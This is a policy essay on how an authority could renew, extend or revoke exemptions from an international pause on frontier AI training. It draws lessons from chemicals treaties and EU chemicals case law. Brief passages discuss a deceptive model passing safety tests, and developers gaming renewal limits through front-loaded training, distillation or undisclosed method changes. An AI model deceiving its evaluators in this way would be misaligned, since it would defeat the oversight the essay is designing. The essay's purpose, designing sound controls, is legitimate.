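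The false alarm exposes a flaw in the rule, because the run now needs until day 171 and loses its last day of training through someone else's mistake. The authority should therefore extend the expiry date by the length of any halt it orders. The compute budget needs no such correction because idle chips don't use any of it. The date should not move automatically when half the chips arrive late. The holder can ask for a renewal, and the authority then decides with newer information about what another 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP would produce.

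The combined rule is least reliable when methods improve partway through training. In the fifth row, the holder's meter records 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the training is equivalent to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP at the old efficiency. Only the tests could detect the difference, and they may miss it, especially if the new method is a form of reinforcement learning that the evaluators didn't apply to their snapshots. The authority can reduce that risk by requiring the holder to report any substantial change of method, and by testing again before training resumes with the new method. It has less protection against the deceptive model in the last row. The budget and the date still limit how much training that model receives, but the authority set those limits before it knew what the model could do.

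## How the chemicals conventions end and extend exemptions

An authority can lose control of an exemption if it grants every extension the holder asks for, even if it set the original end date and compute budget carefully. Governments have ruled on many requests to extend exemptions for dangerous chemicals under three treaties. The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that last for years in the environment and build up in living things. The Minamata Convention covers mercury, and the Montreal Protocol covers substances that destroy the ozone layer.

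Each treaty restricts the substances it lists, allows some uses to continue for a limited time, and leaves extensions to a meeting of the member governments, which the treaties call parties. Countries hold the exemptions, so the governments judging a country's request are its diplomatic equals and may need its support on another matter the same week. A national AI regulator would be freer in judging a company's request, but an international body like the one in the MIRI draft would face much the same difficulty.

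### Five-year exemptions under the Stockholm Convention

When the parties to the Stockholm Convention list a chemical, they also list the uses for which a country may claim a "specific exemption". Under Article 4, as reproduced in the convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions*, a government claims an exemption by writing to the secretariat. Nobody has to approve the claim, because the parties accepted that type of use when they listed the chemical. The secretariat keeps a public register of the types of exemption, the countries that hold them and the dates on which they end.

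An exemption ends five years after the chemical's listing takes effect, unless the country named an earlier date. A government that registers two years after the listing takes effect therefore gets only three years. A country that wants longer must submit a report explaining why it still needs the exemption, and the Conference of the Parties may then extend the date by up to five years. The Conference must take account of the special circumstances of developing countries. Article 4 contains no other test and doesn't limit the number of extensions.

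A country can also withdraw from an exemption at any time by writing to the secretariat. Once no country holds a given type of exemption, registration for that type ends permanently without a vote, even for countries that held it before.

The parties have added a calendar for extension requests, which counts back from the last Conference before the exemption expires.

| Months before the meeting | Step |
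|---|---|
| 12 | The country submits its report |
| 11 | The secretariat sends the report to all parties and observers and asks for information |
| 6 | Parties and observers send in what they have |
| 5 | The secretariat passes everything on to the parties |
| 3 | The secretariat circulates its own review, which covers alternatives, costs and ways to control emissions |
| 0 | The Conference decides |

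The Conference meets every two years, so the last meeting before an exemption expires can be almost two years before the expiry date. A country may therefore have to apply nearly three years before it needs the extra time. That lead time is workable for a chemical stockpile but not for a 146-day training run.

Some exemptions have their own expiry dates. Countries that hold the exemption for replacement parts containing UV-328, a plastic additive, may in some cases use it until the product wears out or until 2044, whichever comes first, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Specific Exemptions*.

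### Acceptable purposes, which have no fixed end

The treaty also has a more permissive category, the "acceptable purpose," for chemicals that the parties decided to restrict rather than eliminate. An acceptable purpose has no expiry date. The best-known example is DDT, an insecticide that some countries still spray inside houses to kill mosquitoes that carry malaria. Countries can no longer claim a specific exemption for DDT, but the acceptable purpose remains more than twenty years after the treaty took effect. The parties regularly review whether anyone still needs DDT. A country can leave the DDT register at any time, as the Stockholm Convention's *Expiration and Withdrawal* explains, but it doesn't have to.

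If the parties can't agree, a specific exemption ends but an acceptable purpose continues. Malaria control is a reasonable case for an acceptable purpose, because a failed negotiation could otherwise lead to deaths.

In 2009 the parties listed PFOS, one of the long-lasting fluorine compounds known as "forever chemicals", and made its use in firefighting foam an acceptable purpose. In 2019 they changed that use to a specific exemption with an end date, which led to the first extension request under the convention.

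### The Korean extension

The Republic of Korea made the request, which covered foam containing PFOS or a related compound, PFOA. Korea had already banned the manufacture, import and sale of such foam but still had stockpiles. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025), Korea said it might need more time to dispose of them safely. In the meantime, petrochemical plants and airports might need the foam for large fires that the alternatives couldn't put out.

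The review kept closely to the calendar at first. The secretariat circulated the request on 8 May 2024, almost a year before the Conference opened in Geneva on 28 April 2025. Guatemala, Nigeria, Myanmar, the European Union and Peru sent information between July and October. The Stockholm Convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register* shows that the secretariat circulated a revised request on 10 December and that more information from Korea followed on 27 December. All five had therefore responded to a version that Korea later changed. The secretariat still finished its review by 24 January, but the calendar has no second comment period for a revised request. An authority that copied the calendar should add one, because otherwise a holder could wait until comments close to submit its real request.

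The Conference agreed to extend both exemptions by four years, one year less than the maximum, to 2 June 2030. The EU had decided beforehand to support Korea's request because it followed the agreed process and would apply only to Korea.

Korea's request was an easy first case. The exemptions allow no new production of either chemical for foam, so Korea was asking for time to use up what it already had. This is also the only request so far, according to another Stockholm Convention page with the same title, *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register*. There is therefore no precedent for how the Conference would treat a country that wanted to keep a factory open, which would be closer to a developer's request for more training.

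### UV-328 and the route around Article 4

The same Conference also created a new exemption for UV-328, a chemical it had already banned. Manufacturers add UV-328 to plastics and coatings to protect them from sunlight. The parties listed it for elimination in 2023, with exemptions for uses such as car parts and blood-collection tubes but none specifically for aircraft. Under Article 4, a country can only register for an exemption that the listing already contains, so Ethiopia proposed amending the listing to cover the aerospace industry.

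The argument for the amendment was that aviation needed time to find substitutes and use up spare parts. This has some force, since aircraft stay in service for decades and manufacturers must qualify a new material before using it. The Council of the European Union accepted the argument for civilian and military aircraft, on condition that the exemption be as short as possible and no longer than five years.

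The exemption the parties adopted covers sealing tape for insulation blankets and decking, and adhesives and coatings for a long list of aircraft assemblies, from interiors to flight controls. South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment described it in a notice as an exemption for tape and adhesives, without mentioning coatings.

The coatings most angered IPEN, an international network of groups that campaign against toxic chemicals. In its statement from the meeting, *유해 플라스틱 화학 물질 금지에 대한 국가 간 합의*, IPEN objected that the parties had never before reopened a ban to add exemptions. It also said that they added coatings in a closed session, without documented evidence, and that this could raise use to 200 times what the industry had requested. IPEN doesn't explain that figure, so it is best treated as a campaigner's estimate. The complaint about procedure is stronger,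 because Korea had to give a year's notice and go through a secretariat review to keep using old foam, while the final scope of the UV-328 exemption emerged during the meeting.

The parties seem to have been uneasy too, since they called the situation unique and urged each other not to use amendments in this way again. The appeal isn't binding, and *Ominous exemptions*, a report in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, described the decision as part of a worrying trend. A training pause would have the same weakness if a developer that couldn't get a renewal could ask for a new category of exemption instead. The authority could prevent this by requiring at least as much notice and evidence for a new category as for a renewal.

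### The Minamata Convention's single extension

The Minamata Convention, negotiated more than a decade later, kept the five-year exemption but limited how often it could be extended. Its annexes set phase-out dates for each type of mercury product and each industrial process that uses mercury. Under Article 6, a country may register an exemption from a phase-out date and must explain why it needs one. The exemption expires five years after the phase-out date unless the country chose a shorter period. The Conference may then extend it for up to five more years, but only once per product and phase-out date. No exemption may remain in effect more than ten years after the phase-out date.

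In considering an extension, the Conference must take "due account" of three things, which the Minamata Convention's *Extension of exemptions pursuant to article 6 of the Convention* (2025) sets out:

- a report from the country that justifies the extension and describes what it has done, and plans to do, to make the exemption unnecessary;
- the available information, including on alternatives with less mercury or none;
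- the country's work on safe storage of mercury and disposal of mercury waste.

The Conference has to consider the answers, but Article 6 doesn't require it to refuse an extension if they are poor.

Most of the early product phase-outs fell in 2020, so the exemptions from them were due to end in 2025. Thirteen countries held exemptions, and none had given one up early by July 2025. Three asked the November Conference for more time.

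| Country | First request | Main reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Nine product types to 2030, most of them for manufacture and export as well as import | No money for the phase-out | Four types, import only: one to 2027, one to 2028 and two to 2030 |
| India | Six types to 2030 | More time needed in rural and remote regions | Four types to 2030 |
| Thailand | Six types to 2030 | Regulations, customs codes and product tests unfinished | All six to 2030 |

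In its original submission, the Minamata Convention's *Request to extend the exemptions pursuant to paragraph 6 of article 6* (2025), Bangladesh said it had expected outside help but had lost out to other applicants for money from a fund attached to the convention. It acknowledged that it lacked research and market information on alternatives, and that it had too little data on its mercury stocks to answer on storage and disposal. It gave the same answers for all nine product types, including skin-lightening creams.

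Thailand submitted a much longer document under the same title, the Minamata Convention's *Request to extend the exemptions pursuant to paragraph 6 of article 6* (2025). Thailand had published a product standard in 2024 but still had to hold hearings, issue regulations and prepare laboratories to test products. A two-year study of the law's effects was due to begin only in mid-2025, months before the exemption expired. Thailand reported that only one of 45 factories making electrical switches and fluorescent lamps used mercury as a raw material. This suggests that its industry had largely stopped using mercury and that its rules had fallen behind, though the figure doesn't cover imported products.

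### Who objected, and what changed

The African Group thought the requests failed the convention's criteria and wanted to send the three countries to the committee that deals with non-compliance, according to the *Daily report for 4 November 2025* (2025) from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers environmental talks. Switzerland, Uruguay and the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, agreed. The United States wanted the Conference to decide the matter itself. Other delegates worried about the precedent and the treaty's credibility, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 4 November 2025* (2025).

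IPEN also opposed the extensions. In a speech published in IPEN's *Interventions*, its co-chair, Yuyun Ismawati, argued that countries had had more than five years to prepare and that some of those with exemptions had received international money to phase mercury out. She also said that some countries import mercury under an exemption and export it to places where small-scale miners use it to extract gold. IPEN therefore wanted exemption holders to disclose where their mercury came from and who traded it. She named no country and gave no quantities, but any exemption tied to a purpose carries this risk, because permission to obtain mercury or a large cluster of chips for one use makes it easier to obtain for another.

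The Conference's president asked the three countries to settle the matter with their critics on the sidelines. Two days later, Bangladesh had submitted a revised request and India promised to submit one that evening (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 6 November 2025*, 2025). Bangladesh dropped manufacture and export from its request altogether, along with the creams, the fluorescent lamps and the measuring devices. India dropped two of its six product types. Thailand, whose original request was the most detailed, doesn't appear to have revised it.

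On the last day, the Conference granted all three requests without further discussion. The Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/7* (2025) welcomes the extra information from two of the three countries but contains no finding that any of the three met the criteria. It also notes that every other exemption from the 2020 dates would expire after 31 December 2025. The current end dates are in the convention's public register.

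The African Group got the clearer procedure it had asked for. Under the Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/6* (2025), a country must apply at least two months, and preferably six, ahead of the last Conference before its exemption expires. It is expected to answer the three questions separately for each product. These requirements would have ruled out Bangladesh's single set of answers, and probably India's request too, which reached the Conference as a paper during the meeting. But the timetable has no comment period and no independent review by the secretariat. Two months is also very little time for other governments to check a claim that no alternative exists.

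### Methyl bromide: approval by the tonne

The parties to the Montreal Protocol treated methyl bromide differently. Growers inject this gas into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries had to end production and imports for ordinary uses at the start of 2005, and developing countries ten years later. Both could ask for "critical-use" exemptions, each of which allows a stated number of tonnes for a stated use, normally for one year. A country that wants another exemption for the following year has to make its case again.

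In 1997 the parties agreed on conditions for permission, unlike the considerations in the Minamata Convention. A government must show that losing methyl bromide would cause significant market disruption and that the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative. It must also show that users are doing what is feasible to reduce use and emissions, that existing stocks can't meet the need, and that someone is making a proper effort to develop alternatives and get them approved.

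A standing committee of technical experts examines each request before the parties decide on it. The committee can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing. For example, it has recommended a smaller amount where growers could manage with a lower dose under gas-tight plastic sheeting.

The system began badly. The parties failed to agree on the first exemptions at their regular meeting in November 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary one the following March. They approved about 16,000 tonnes for developed countries in 2005. The United States received 9,553 tonnes, or 37% of its 1991 consumption. Its limit in 2004, before the ban took effect, had been 30%. Part of the 2005 amount had to come from stocks, but the exemption still allowed American growers to use more than the country could have produced or imported for them in 2004.

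After that the American amounts fell steadily.

| Year | Approved critical use in the United States, tonnes |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 |
| 2008 | 5,356 |
| 2011 | 2,055 |
| 2014 | 442 |
| 2016 | 235 |
| 2017 | 0 |

The tonnage fell by an average of 29% a year from 2005 to 2016. By the early 2020s, the parties were approving less than 100 tonnes a year for all countries combined. The committee was only partly responsible, because other fumigants came onto the market and governments began to ask for less. But having to make a request every year made each government look for those reductions, which could then be seen in the tonnage.

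The treaty also has a second exemption for methyl bromide, which lets exporters and port authorities use it to kill pests in traded goods such as timber and grain. This exemption has no tonnage limit and no expiry date. Use under it stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year for most of two decades, while critical uses almost disappeared. The lack of any limit probably explains some of this difference, but importing countries also often require the treatment, and there are fewer alternatives for cargo that must be cleared within a week than for strawberry fields.

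Cuts in methyl bromide tonnage are a better guide to reduced harm than cuts in a compute budget would be, because a tonne released in 2016 did about as much damage to ozone as one released in 2005. If training efficiency tripled each year, an authority that cut a developer's compute budget by 29% a year would still allow stronger models.

### Which rules did the work

Default expiry has the best record. Ten of the thirteen countries with mercury product exemptions let them expire without requesting an extension. One was China, whose exemption allowed it to make mercury thermometers and blood-pressure gauges. Its medical regulator had told manufacturers in 2020 that production must stop at the start of 2026, so they had five years to prepare. Two countries had also let exemptions for making acetaldehyde, an industrial chemical, expire in 2023. Some of the product exemptions may have mattered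 little, since Botswana, Ghana and Madagascar had registered for every listed product, perhaps as a precaution. An exemption's expiry also doesn't prove that the use stopped. But no country voluntarily gave up its exemption before it expired, although any could have, and probably few would have done so without an end date.

Expiry also gave the objectors more leverage in the three contested cases. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) notes that the convention's rules leave open whether parties may vote on matters of substance. In practice, parties therefore look for consensus. Without consensus, the exemptions would have ended less than eight weeks after the meeting, which probably explains why Bangladesh cut its request by more than half in a few days.

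Two other negotiations that week went the opposite way because the mercury use would continue if talks failed. All but two parties wanted to end the trade in dental amalgam, a filling material that contains mercury, by 2030. One of the two insisted on 2034 and the other wanted no date, and the meeting settled on 2034. The parties also discussed the use of mercury to produce vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic. Only China refused to accept the evidence that factories could do without mercury, according to the Zero Mercury Working Group's *ZMWG summary and considerations on the outcome of COP 6*, and the parties put off the decision until their next Conference. The group's *Seventh Conference of the Parties of the Minamata Convention on Mercury* gives the date of that Conference as September 2027.

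This matters for the vetoes in the MIRI draft. If exemptions expire unless both the United States and China agree to renew them, either country can end a training run that worries it, but it could also refuse a harmless renewal to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute. If exemptions continue until both agree to stop them, the country whose developer holds the exemption can keep it in force alone.

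Case review varied much more in quality. The Minamata Conference had three criteria and many doubts that the requests met them, but it granted every request still before it. Its scrutiny did narrow two requests. The Montreal reviewers achieved more because they had binding conditions, a technical committee that could recommend less than the full amount, and another chance to cut the amount a year later. A panel that can only accept or refuse will often accept, because refusing may seem out of proportion to a small doubt.

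The absolute end date is still untested. Bangladesh, India and Thailand can't get another extension for the same products and phase-out date, and the ten-year limit falls at the end of 2030. That limit may already have made the extensions easier to accept, because critics were conceding at most five years. A producer also has less reason to complain about a date known so far ahead than about a sudden loss of permission, the kind of grievance that the pesticide maker Chemtura took to arbitration against Canada. But governments can change the limits they set. The UV-328 decision came only two years after the ban, and the parties to the Minamata Convention could likewise amend a phase-out date if enough of them wanted to.

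Time also helps chemicals authorities, because substitutes usually become cheaper and better. A generous extension may therefore only delay the end of a use already in decline. Frontier developers, by contrast, have so far wanted more compute each year, and a successful run under one exemption would give its holder a reason to ask for a larger one.

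## Deciding whether to renew an exemption

The example run's exemption ends on day 170, so under the Stockholm Convention's 12-month lead time, a renewal request would be due 195 days before training starts. Nobody would know by then whether the run would need an extension.

In one example, an exemption holder receives only half the chips it planned for, so it trains on 50,000 H100-equivalents and pays $2.4 million a day in rent. By day 170 it has used 2.7 × 10^26 of the planned 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and it needs another 141 days to finish, including time for four more tests. Its compute budget of 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP already covers the remaining work, so it is asking only for a later expiry date.

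### A calendar for a run in progress

Suppose the holder must apply 70 days before the exemption ends.

| Day | Step | FLOP used |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The holder applies | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 107 | The authority accepts the application as complete or rejects it | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 128 | Outsiders' comments close, just after the fourth scheduled test | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 140 | Reviewers send their draft findings to the holder | 2.3 × 10^26 |
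| 147 | The holder replies | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 154–156 | Evaluators carry out the fifth scheduled test | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 160 | The authority decides | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 170 | The exemption ends unless the authority has renewed it | 2.7 × 10^26 |

The authority decides after the fifth test because the model changes a great deal during the review. By day 160 it has received 60% more training than when the holder applied, so findings from the day-100 snapshot would be out of date. If the model fails that test, the authority still has time for a week's retest before day 170.

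Seventy days is only slightly more than the two-month minimum for mercury exemptions. It would be too short for an authority starting from nothing, but this one already has the chip logs, the training code and the results of three tests on day 100. It would need reviewers who are free when the application arrives, which is expensive. An exemption for a whole class of runs, such as driving systems, may last for years and could use a slower calendar. Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to settle such details outside the main agreement, as they did with nuclear inspections, which would make the dates easier to change if training runs get shorter.

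### What the holder must submit and prove

The EU's main chemicals law, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, contains a detailed model for the renewal application. Companies need an authorisation to use certain "substances of very high concern", many of which cause cancer or harm fertility. Each authorisation has a review date, set case by case. To continue past that date, the holder must submit a review report, which may refer to the original application for anything that hasn't changed. The holder must update its analysis of alternatives and describe any relevant research. If a suitable alternative now exists, the holder must add a plan for switching, with a timetable. If it can't show that the risk is under control, it must also update its case that the benefits outweigh the risk.

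For a training run, the holder would report the FLOP used, any new methods or data and every test result since the grant, along with the reason for the delay. The holder should also forecast what the remaining training will add to the model's abilities, so the authority can later compare the forecast with the result.

REACH puts the burden of proof on the applicant. In *Commission v Sweden* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the European Commission's 2016 authorisation of two lead-based paint pigments. The Commission accepted that the applicant had to show there was no suitable alternative, but complained that a lower court had demanded an impossible degree of certainty. The Court of Justice held that absolute certainty was not required, but that the Commission was wrong to grant the authorisation while it still had doubts. The Commission had allowed the pigments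 only where nothing else would perform as well, and had told users to report later on whether alternatives existed. An AI authority would make the same mistake if it renewed an exemption on condition that the holder justify the need for it afterwards.

Under EU case law, an applicant's submission may now contain only "negligible" uncertainty, according to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, which followed an inquiry into delays under REACH. That standard suits facts that a developer controls, such as its FLOP count or its reason for wanting more training. It would rule out almost every renewal if applied to the dangers of a frontier model, because available tests leave far more than negligible doubt about them. Some supporters of a pause would welcome that result. An authority that wants to allow some renewals should decide in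 advance which test results are good enough, or reviewers will apply a different standard to each holder.

### Five tests and how they become formalities

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines when governments should loosen or end a worldwide limit on training compute. Finke wants conditions that track the real risk and that everyone can verify, but observes that these aims usually conflict. Companies with money at stake will also work hard to satisfy a condition, whatever its purpose. Both problems also arise when deciding on a single exemption.

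**Continuing need.** Suppose the example run has a medical purpose and a target score on a set of drug-interaction problems. The holder can plot each snapshot's score against the FLOP spent and estimate what the remaining 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP would add. If the fifth snapshot already meets the target, or the scores have stopped rising, the holder no longer needs the exemption. If the authority accepts an unfinished run as proof of need, every holder that asks for more time will pass the test, because each of them has an unfinished run. The Stockholm Convention leaves room for this, because a country must justify its "continuing need" but may do so in any format. Under REACH, the European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025) now tells applicants to justify each function they need and the level of performance, and to avoid phrases such as "for demanding sectors",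 which is about as vague as "for medical research".

**No safer alternative.** A specialised model, or an existing model combined with medical software, might do the job. The authority could set aside 1% of the compute budget, 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, to train a specialised model for comparison. Another team should train it, because the holder would benefit if it performed badly. The authority should also ask outsiders about alternatives. In the pigment case, one outsider reported alternatives for every use in the application, and two EU countries and Norway said they did without the pigments in yellow road markings. The Commission argued that substitutes had to perform just as well as the original. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that this would defeat the purpose of the law, which is to replace dangerous substances. An AI authority should likewise accept some loss of performance,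 but it would have to test whether the alternative is safer. If Kaplan is right about heavy reinforcement learning, a smaller model could be less safe.

**Progress towards needing no exemption.** REACH's switching plans make sense for chemicals, but an AI developer could progress towards needing no exemption in a way that defeats the pause. The example run uses 500 times the compute at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. If training efficiency triples every year, a developer could produce an equally capable model below that threshold in about 5.7 years. If efficiency increases 60-fold every year, it would take 18 months. The developer would then need no exemption for a model that is just as dangerous. A better measure of progress is whether the holder has moved its work to narrower models or completed the safety research it promised when it received the exemption. This test matters more for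 exemptions that come up for renewal every few years than for a single run, which ends anyway.

To assess compliance so far, an inspector can check the chip logs, the register of snapshots, the test dates and whether the holder reported changes of method. Because this evidence is the easiest to collect, a busy authority may rely on it too much. A clean record shows that the holder followed the rules, but gives little information about what the model can do. Finke similarly argues that an absence of AI incidents is a poor reason to loosen an agreement, since it's weak evidence that less restricted development would be safe. When deciding on renewal, the authority can still take account of breaches too small to justify revocation, for example by reducing the budget or adding inspections.

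**Current risk.** The authority has to judge the model that will exist at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which will have been trained with twice as much compute as the model in the fifth test. It can extrapolate from the test scores and training loss of all five snapshots, and it should apply current safety standards even if the exemption was granted under weaker ones. It may be tempted to reuse the assessment from the original grant, or to treat a pass as reassuring after the tests have stopped distinguishing safe models from dangerous ones.

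The five tests shouldn't carry equal weight. A holder that fails on compliance or current risk should get no renewal, however useful its work. Need and alternatives are better used to decide how much more training to allow. As with methyl bromide exemptions, the authority could grant part of a request, perhaps 10^26 FLOP, and look at the results before allowing the rest.

### If the authority misses the deadline

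Suppose the authority still hasn't decided on day 170. Under a lapse rule, the exemption ends and training stops, while under a hold-over rule, the exemption continues until the authority decides. If the decision comes 30 days late, a lapse rule costs the holder up to 72 million dollars in rent, or less if the chips can do other lawful work. A hold-over rule lets the holder train the model for another 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about a tenth of the planned run.

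Hold-over is the general rule for federal licences in the United States. Under section 558(c) of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity has made a "timely and sufficient" application for renewal, the licence "does not expire until the application has been finally determined by the agency". This rule is meant to protect licence holders from slow officials. The same subsection requires notice before most revocations.

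The Act's definition of a licence includes charters and statutory exemptions, so the rule would probably apply to exemptions from an American training pause. A lawyer for the authority could argue that a run with a planned end isn't an activity "of a continuing nature", but the holder would reply that the chips run continuously. To prevent the rule from applying, Congress would have to exclude it expressly, because a later law overrides the Act only if it says so. Otherwise the authority could best protect itself by setting strict rules on what an application must contain, which the word "sufficient" allows.

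It's also unclear how hold-over affects a compute budget. In the half-speed run, the budget has 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP left, so the holder could complete its training while it waits. A holder that had used up its budget would still have a valid exemption, but arguably no right to train. A statute should state that hold-over extends only the expiry date, not the compute budget.

### Hold-over in the EU's chemicals law

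Article 61 of REACH has a similar rule. *Granting of authorisations* (2018) explains that an authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides to amend or withdraw it, provided that the holder sends its review report at least 18 months before the review date. In the version that Britain kept after leaving the EU, the chemicals agency has ten months to draft an opinion, the applicant has about two months to comment, the agency has about two months to revise the opinion and half a month to send it, and the minister has six months to decide. These steps add up to about 20 months, so officials who receive a report 18 months ahead could meet every deadline and still decide after the review date.

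A separate rule covers first applications. When the EU bans using a substance without an authorisation, a company that applies at least 18 months before the ban starts can keep using the substance until the Commission decides. More than 90% of applicants have met that deadline, according to ClientEarth, an environmental law group. While they wait, these companies operate without the limits and monitoring that an authorisation would impose.

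Two EU court rulings showed that annulling an authorisation can remove its limits without stopping sales. In 2019 the General Court annulled the pigment authorisation with immediate effect, believing, as the Commission had told it, that this would stop the sales and protect people's health. Instead, the company became an applicant awaiting a decision again, free to sell the pigments without the authorisation's limits of 2,100 tonnes a year for one and 900 for the other. The Court of Justice corrected the mistake in 2021 by keeping the annulled authorisation's effects in force until the Commission made a new decision.

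In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled most of an authorisation for chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in metal plating. The University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023) explains that the court delayed the annulment's effect for a year because the use would otherwise have had no specific regulation. The year ended on 20 April 2024 without a new decision, and the European Commission had still not replaced the authorisation in May 2025. The deadline put no direct pressure on the companies, because they could keep using chromium trioxide after it passed. The authorisation's conditions also no longer bound them, so workers and people living near the plants lost that protection.

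Delays are normal in this system. The Commission has three months to draft a decision once its expert committees have given their opinions. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* found in June 2025 that it took 14.5 months on average, and that some cases took up to 54 months to complete. The Commission blamed the large number of applications, the time needed to absorb court rulings and disagreements among member states. The Ombudsman accepted that these might have added to the delays but not that they excused them, and also criticised the Commission's internal procedures, which split the work between two departments.

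Weak applications contributed too. The initial check established only that an applicant had filled in every part, so a company could submit a poor application on time and keep using the substance while officials asked for more information. The Ombudsman recommended rejecting such applications promptly, and the day-107 step in the calendar above is meant to do this. A delay of 11.5 months beyond the limit, the REACH average, would make a hold-over review of the half-speed run pointless because the run would finish after 141 days.

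### How a lapse rule can turn into hold-over

A lapse rule does little if the authority can easily grant itself more time. EU pesticide approvals end on a fixed date, but the Commission may extend them when a renewal is late for reasons beyond the applicant's control. The EU General Court's *Pollinis France v Commission* (2025) concerned boscalid, a fungicide whose approval was due to end in July 2018. The renewal application arrived in June 2015, but the first draft assessment appeared only in November 2018. In August 2019 the EU's food safety agency asked for more information on 122 points, and the applicant replied within weeks. The Commission extended the approval six times, eventually to April 2026. One of those extensions was in a regulation covering 50 substances, which leaves little room for judging each on its merits.

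The General Court ruled in November 2025 that the Commission may not grant such extensions automatically or systematically, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025), a press release on three related cases. One of them, brought by the campaign group PAN Europe, concerned dimoxystrobin, another fungicide. The challenged extension was its seventh, according to PAN Europe's *Lessons from recent EU verdicts on pesticides* (2026), and the Commission refused to renew the approval in 2023. Farmers had therefore kept using a substance for years that then failed its review. Each extension must now match the actual progress of the assessment, according to PAN Europe's *EU Court severely limits the possibilities for the European Commission*. The group also complains, in *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides*, that the Commission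 has kept proposing extensions for many substances since the ruling, though with individual reasons.

### Choosing a default for training runs

Lapse is the better default for a frontier run because stopping it does little lasting damage. The developer can restart from the latest snapshot, but nobody can undo training a model has already received. An airline or factory that stops for a month may lose customers for good, which is a reasonable ground for hold-over in those industries.

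If an exemption lapses when the authority hasn't decided on renewal in time, the authority can refuse a renewal by doing nothing. Under an agreement like the MIRI draft, either government could stop the other's training run this way without giving a reason. The authority should therefore have to publish its reasons for any delay, and the holder should be able to ask a court to order a decision. Making the authority pay the rent of 2.4 million dollars for each day it is late would add some pressure.

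A short bridging extension could deal with ordinary delays. Fourteen more days would add about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to the half-speed run, or 5% of its planned compute. Given what happened with boscalid, letting the authority repeat the extension would be unwise, so the law itself should allow only one. The law should also state that training stops if a court annuls a renewal, to avoid the kind of confusion that arose over the pigments.

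### Limits on repeated renewals

Finke recommends a five-year term for a worldwide agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. If governments can't agree on the conditions within the five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A fixed term is easy to verify, but Finke warns that developers who expect the agreement to end will prepare for that, and that lobbyists can organise around the date of the extension vote.

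A single exemption holder can also prepare for the renewal decision. If it expects a refusal, it can do the most valuable training first, or use the model to generate data for a successor before the exemption ends. If it expects a renewal, it can plan a run too long to finish in its first term and then argue that stopping partway would be wasteful. Staggered expiry dates would make joint lobbying harder, although each holder would then cite the previous holder's renewal as a precedent.

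A strict cap on renewals is much less dangerous for exemptions than for the pause itself. The pause applies again when an exemption's last permitted renewal ends, but if the pause itself expires, training is no longer restricted. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed an extension of up to five years. The extension took effect in February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to end. The treaty has since expired, which removed its limits on weapons.

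A cap of one renewal, as in the Minamata Convention, is simple, but a developer could avoid it by applying for a new exemption to train the same model further. Any run that starts from weights saved during the earlier run should therefore count as a renewal.

A shrinking budget is more flexible. If each renewal allows at most half the FLOP of the previous term, the total can never exceed twice the original budget B, however many renewals the holder gets:

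B + B/2 + B/4 + … = 2B.

For the example run, that is 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Better training methods weaken the limit. If efficiency triples each year and renewals come every 170 days, each budget provides only 17% less effective compute than the one before, and the total approaches six times the original budget. If efficiency instead rose 60-fold each year, each budget would provide more than three times as much effective compute as the one before.

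The authority could also apply a stricter test each time, such as approval by a majority of reviewers for the first renewal and by all of them for the next. This would make it harder for a holder to get renewals through persistence. But a holder that expects stricter tests later has good reason to ask for as much as possible at the start.

Any fixed limit will sometimes stop a harmless run a few days before it finishes. This can leave the model less safe, because developers often do much of their safety training at the end. A finishing allowance of 1% of the budget would give the half-speed run about three days for that training. Inspectors would have to check the training code, since reinforcement learning meant to make a model safer can also make it more capable.

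Flexibility is easiest to justify when the authority caused the delay. A second renewal could therefore be limited to the days lost to halts the authority ordered, which anyone can count from the record. A broader exception for delays outside the holder's control would be risky, because late chips, failed power supplies and slow reviewers would all qualify. Every renewal also encourages the holder to spend more money in expectation of another, and makes a later refusal harder to defend.

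## Grounds for revoking an exemption during a run

Revoking an exemption during a run withdraws permission already given, whereas refusing a renewal only declines to allow more training. The holder has often spent hundreds of millions of dollars by then, so the exemption should state in advance what can justify revocation. The holder may have broken the rules (fault), the model may have become too risky to train further (danger), or the government may no longer want to allow a run that has met every condition (change of policy).

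### Fault, danger and change of policy

The authority should handle dishonesty and danger as separate grounds for revocation, because a developer that lied about its data may have a harmless model, and a scrupulous developer may have a dangerous one. If it uses the same procedure for both, it will either punish a developer that did nothing wrong or let a dangerous run continue during the slow hearing that is appropriate for an accusation.

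If the authority alleges fault, it can usually wait for the holder's answer before acting, and the holder can often correct the problem. If the ground is danger, the authority should halt the run first and hear the holder afterwards, because the model would otherwise keep training while the two sides argue. A change of policy is rarely urgent, so there is usually time for notice and comment.

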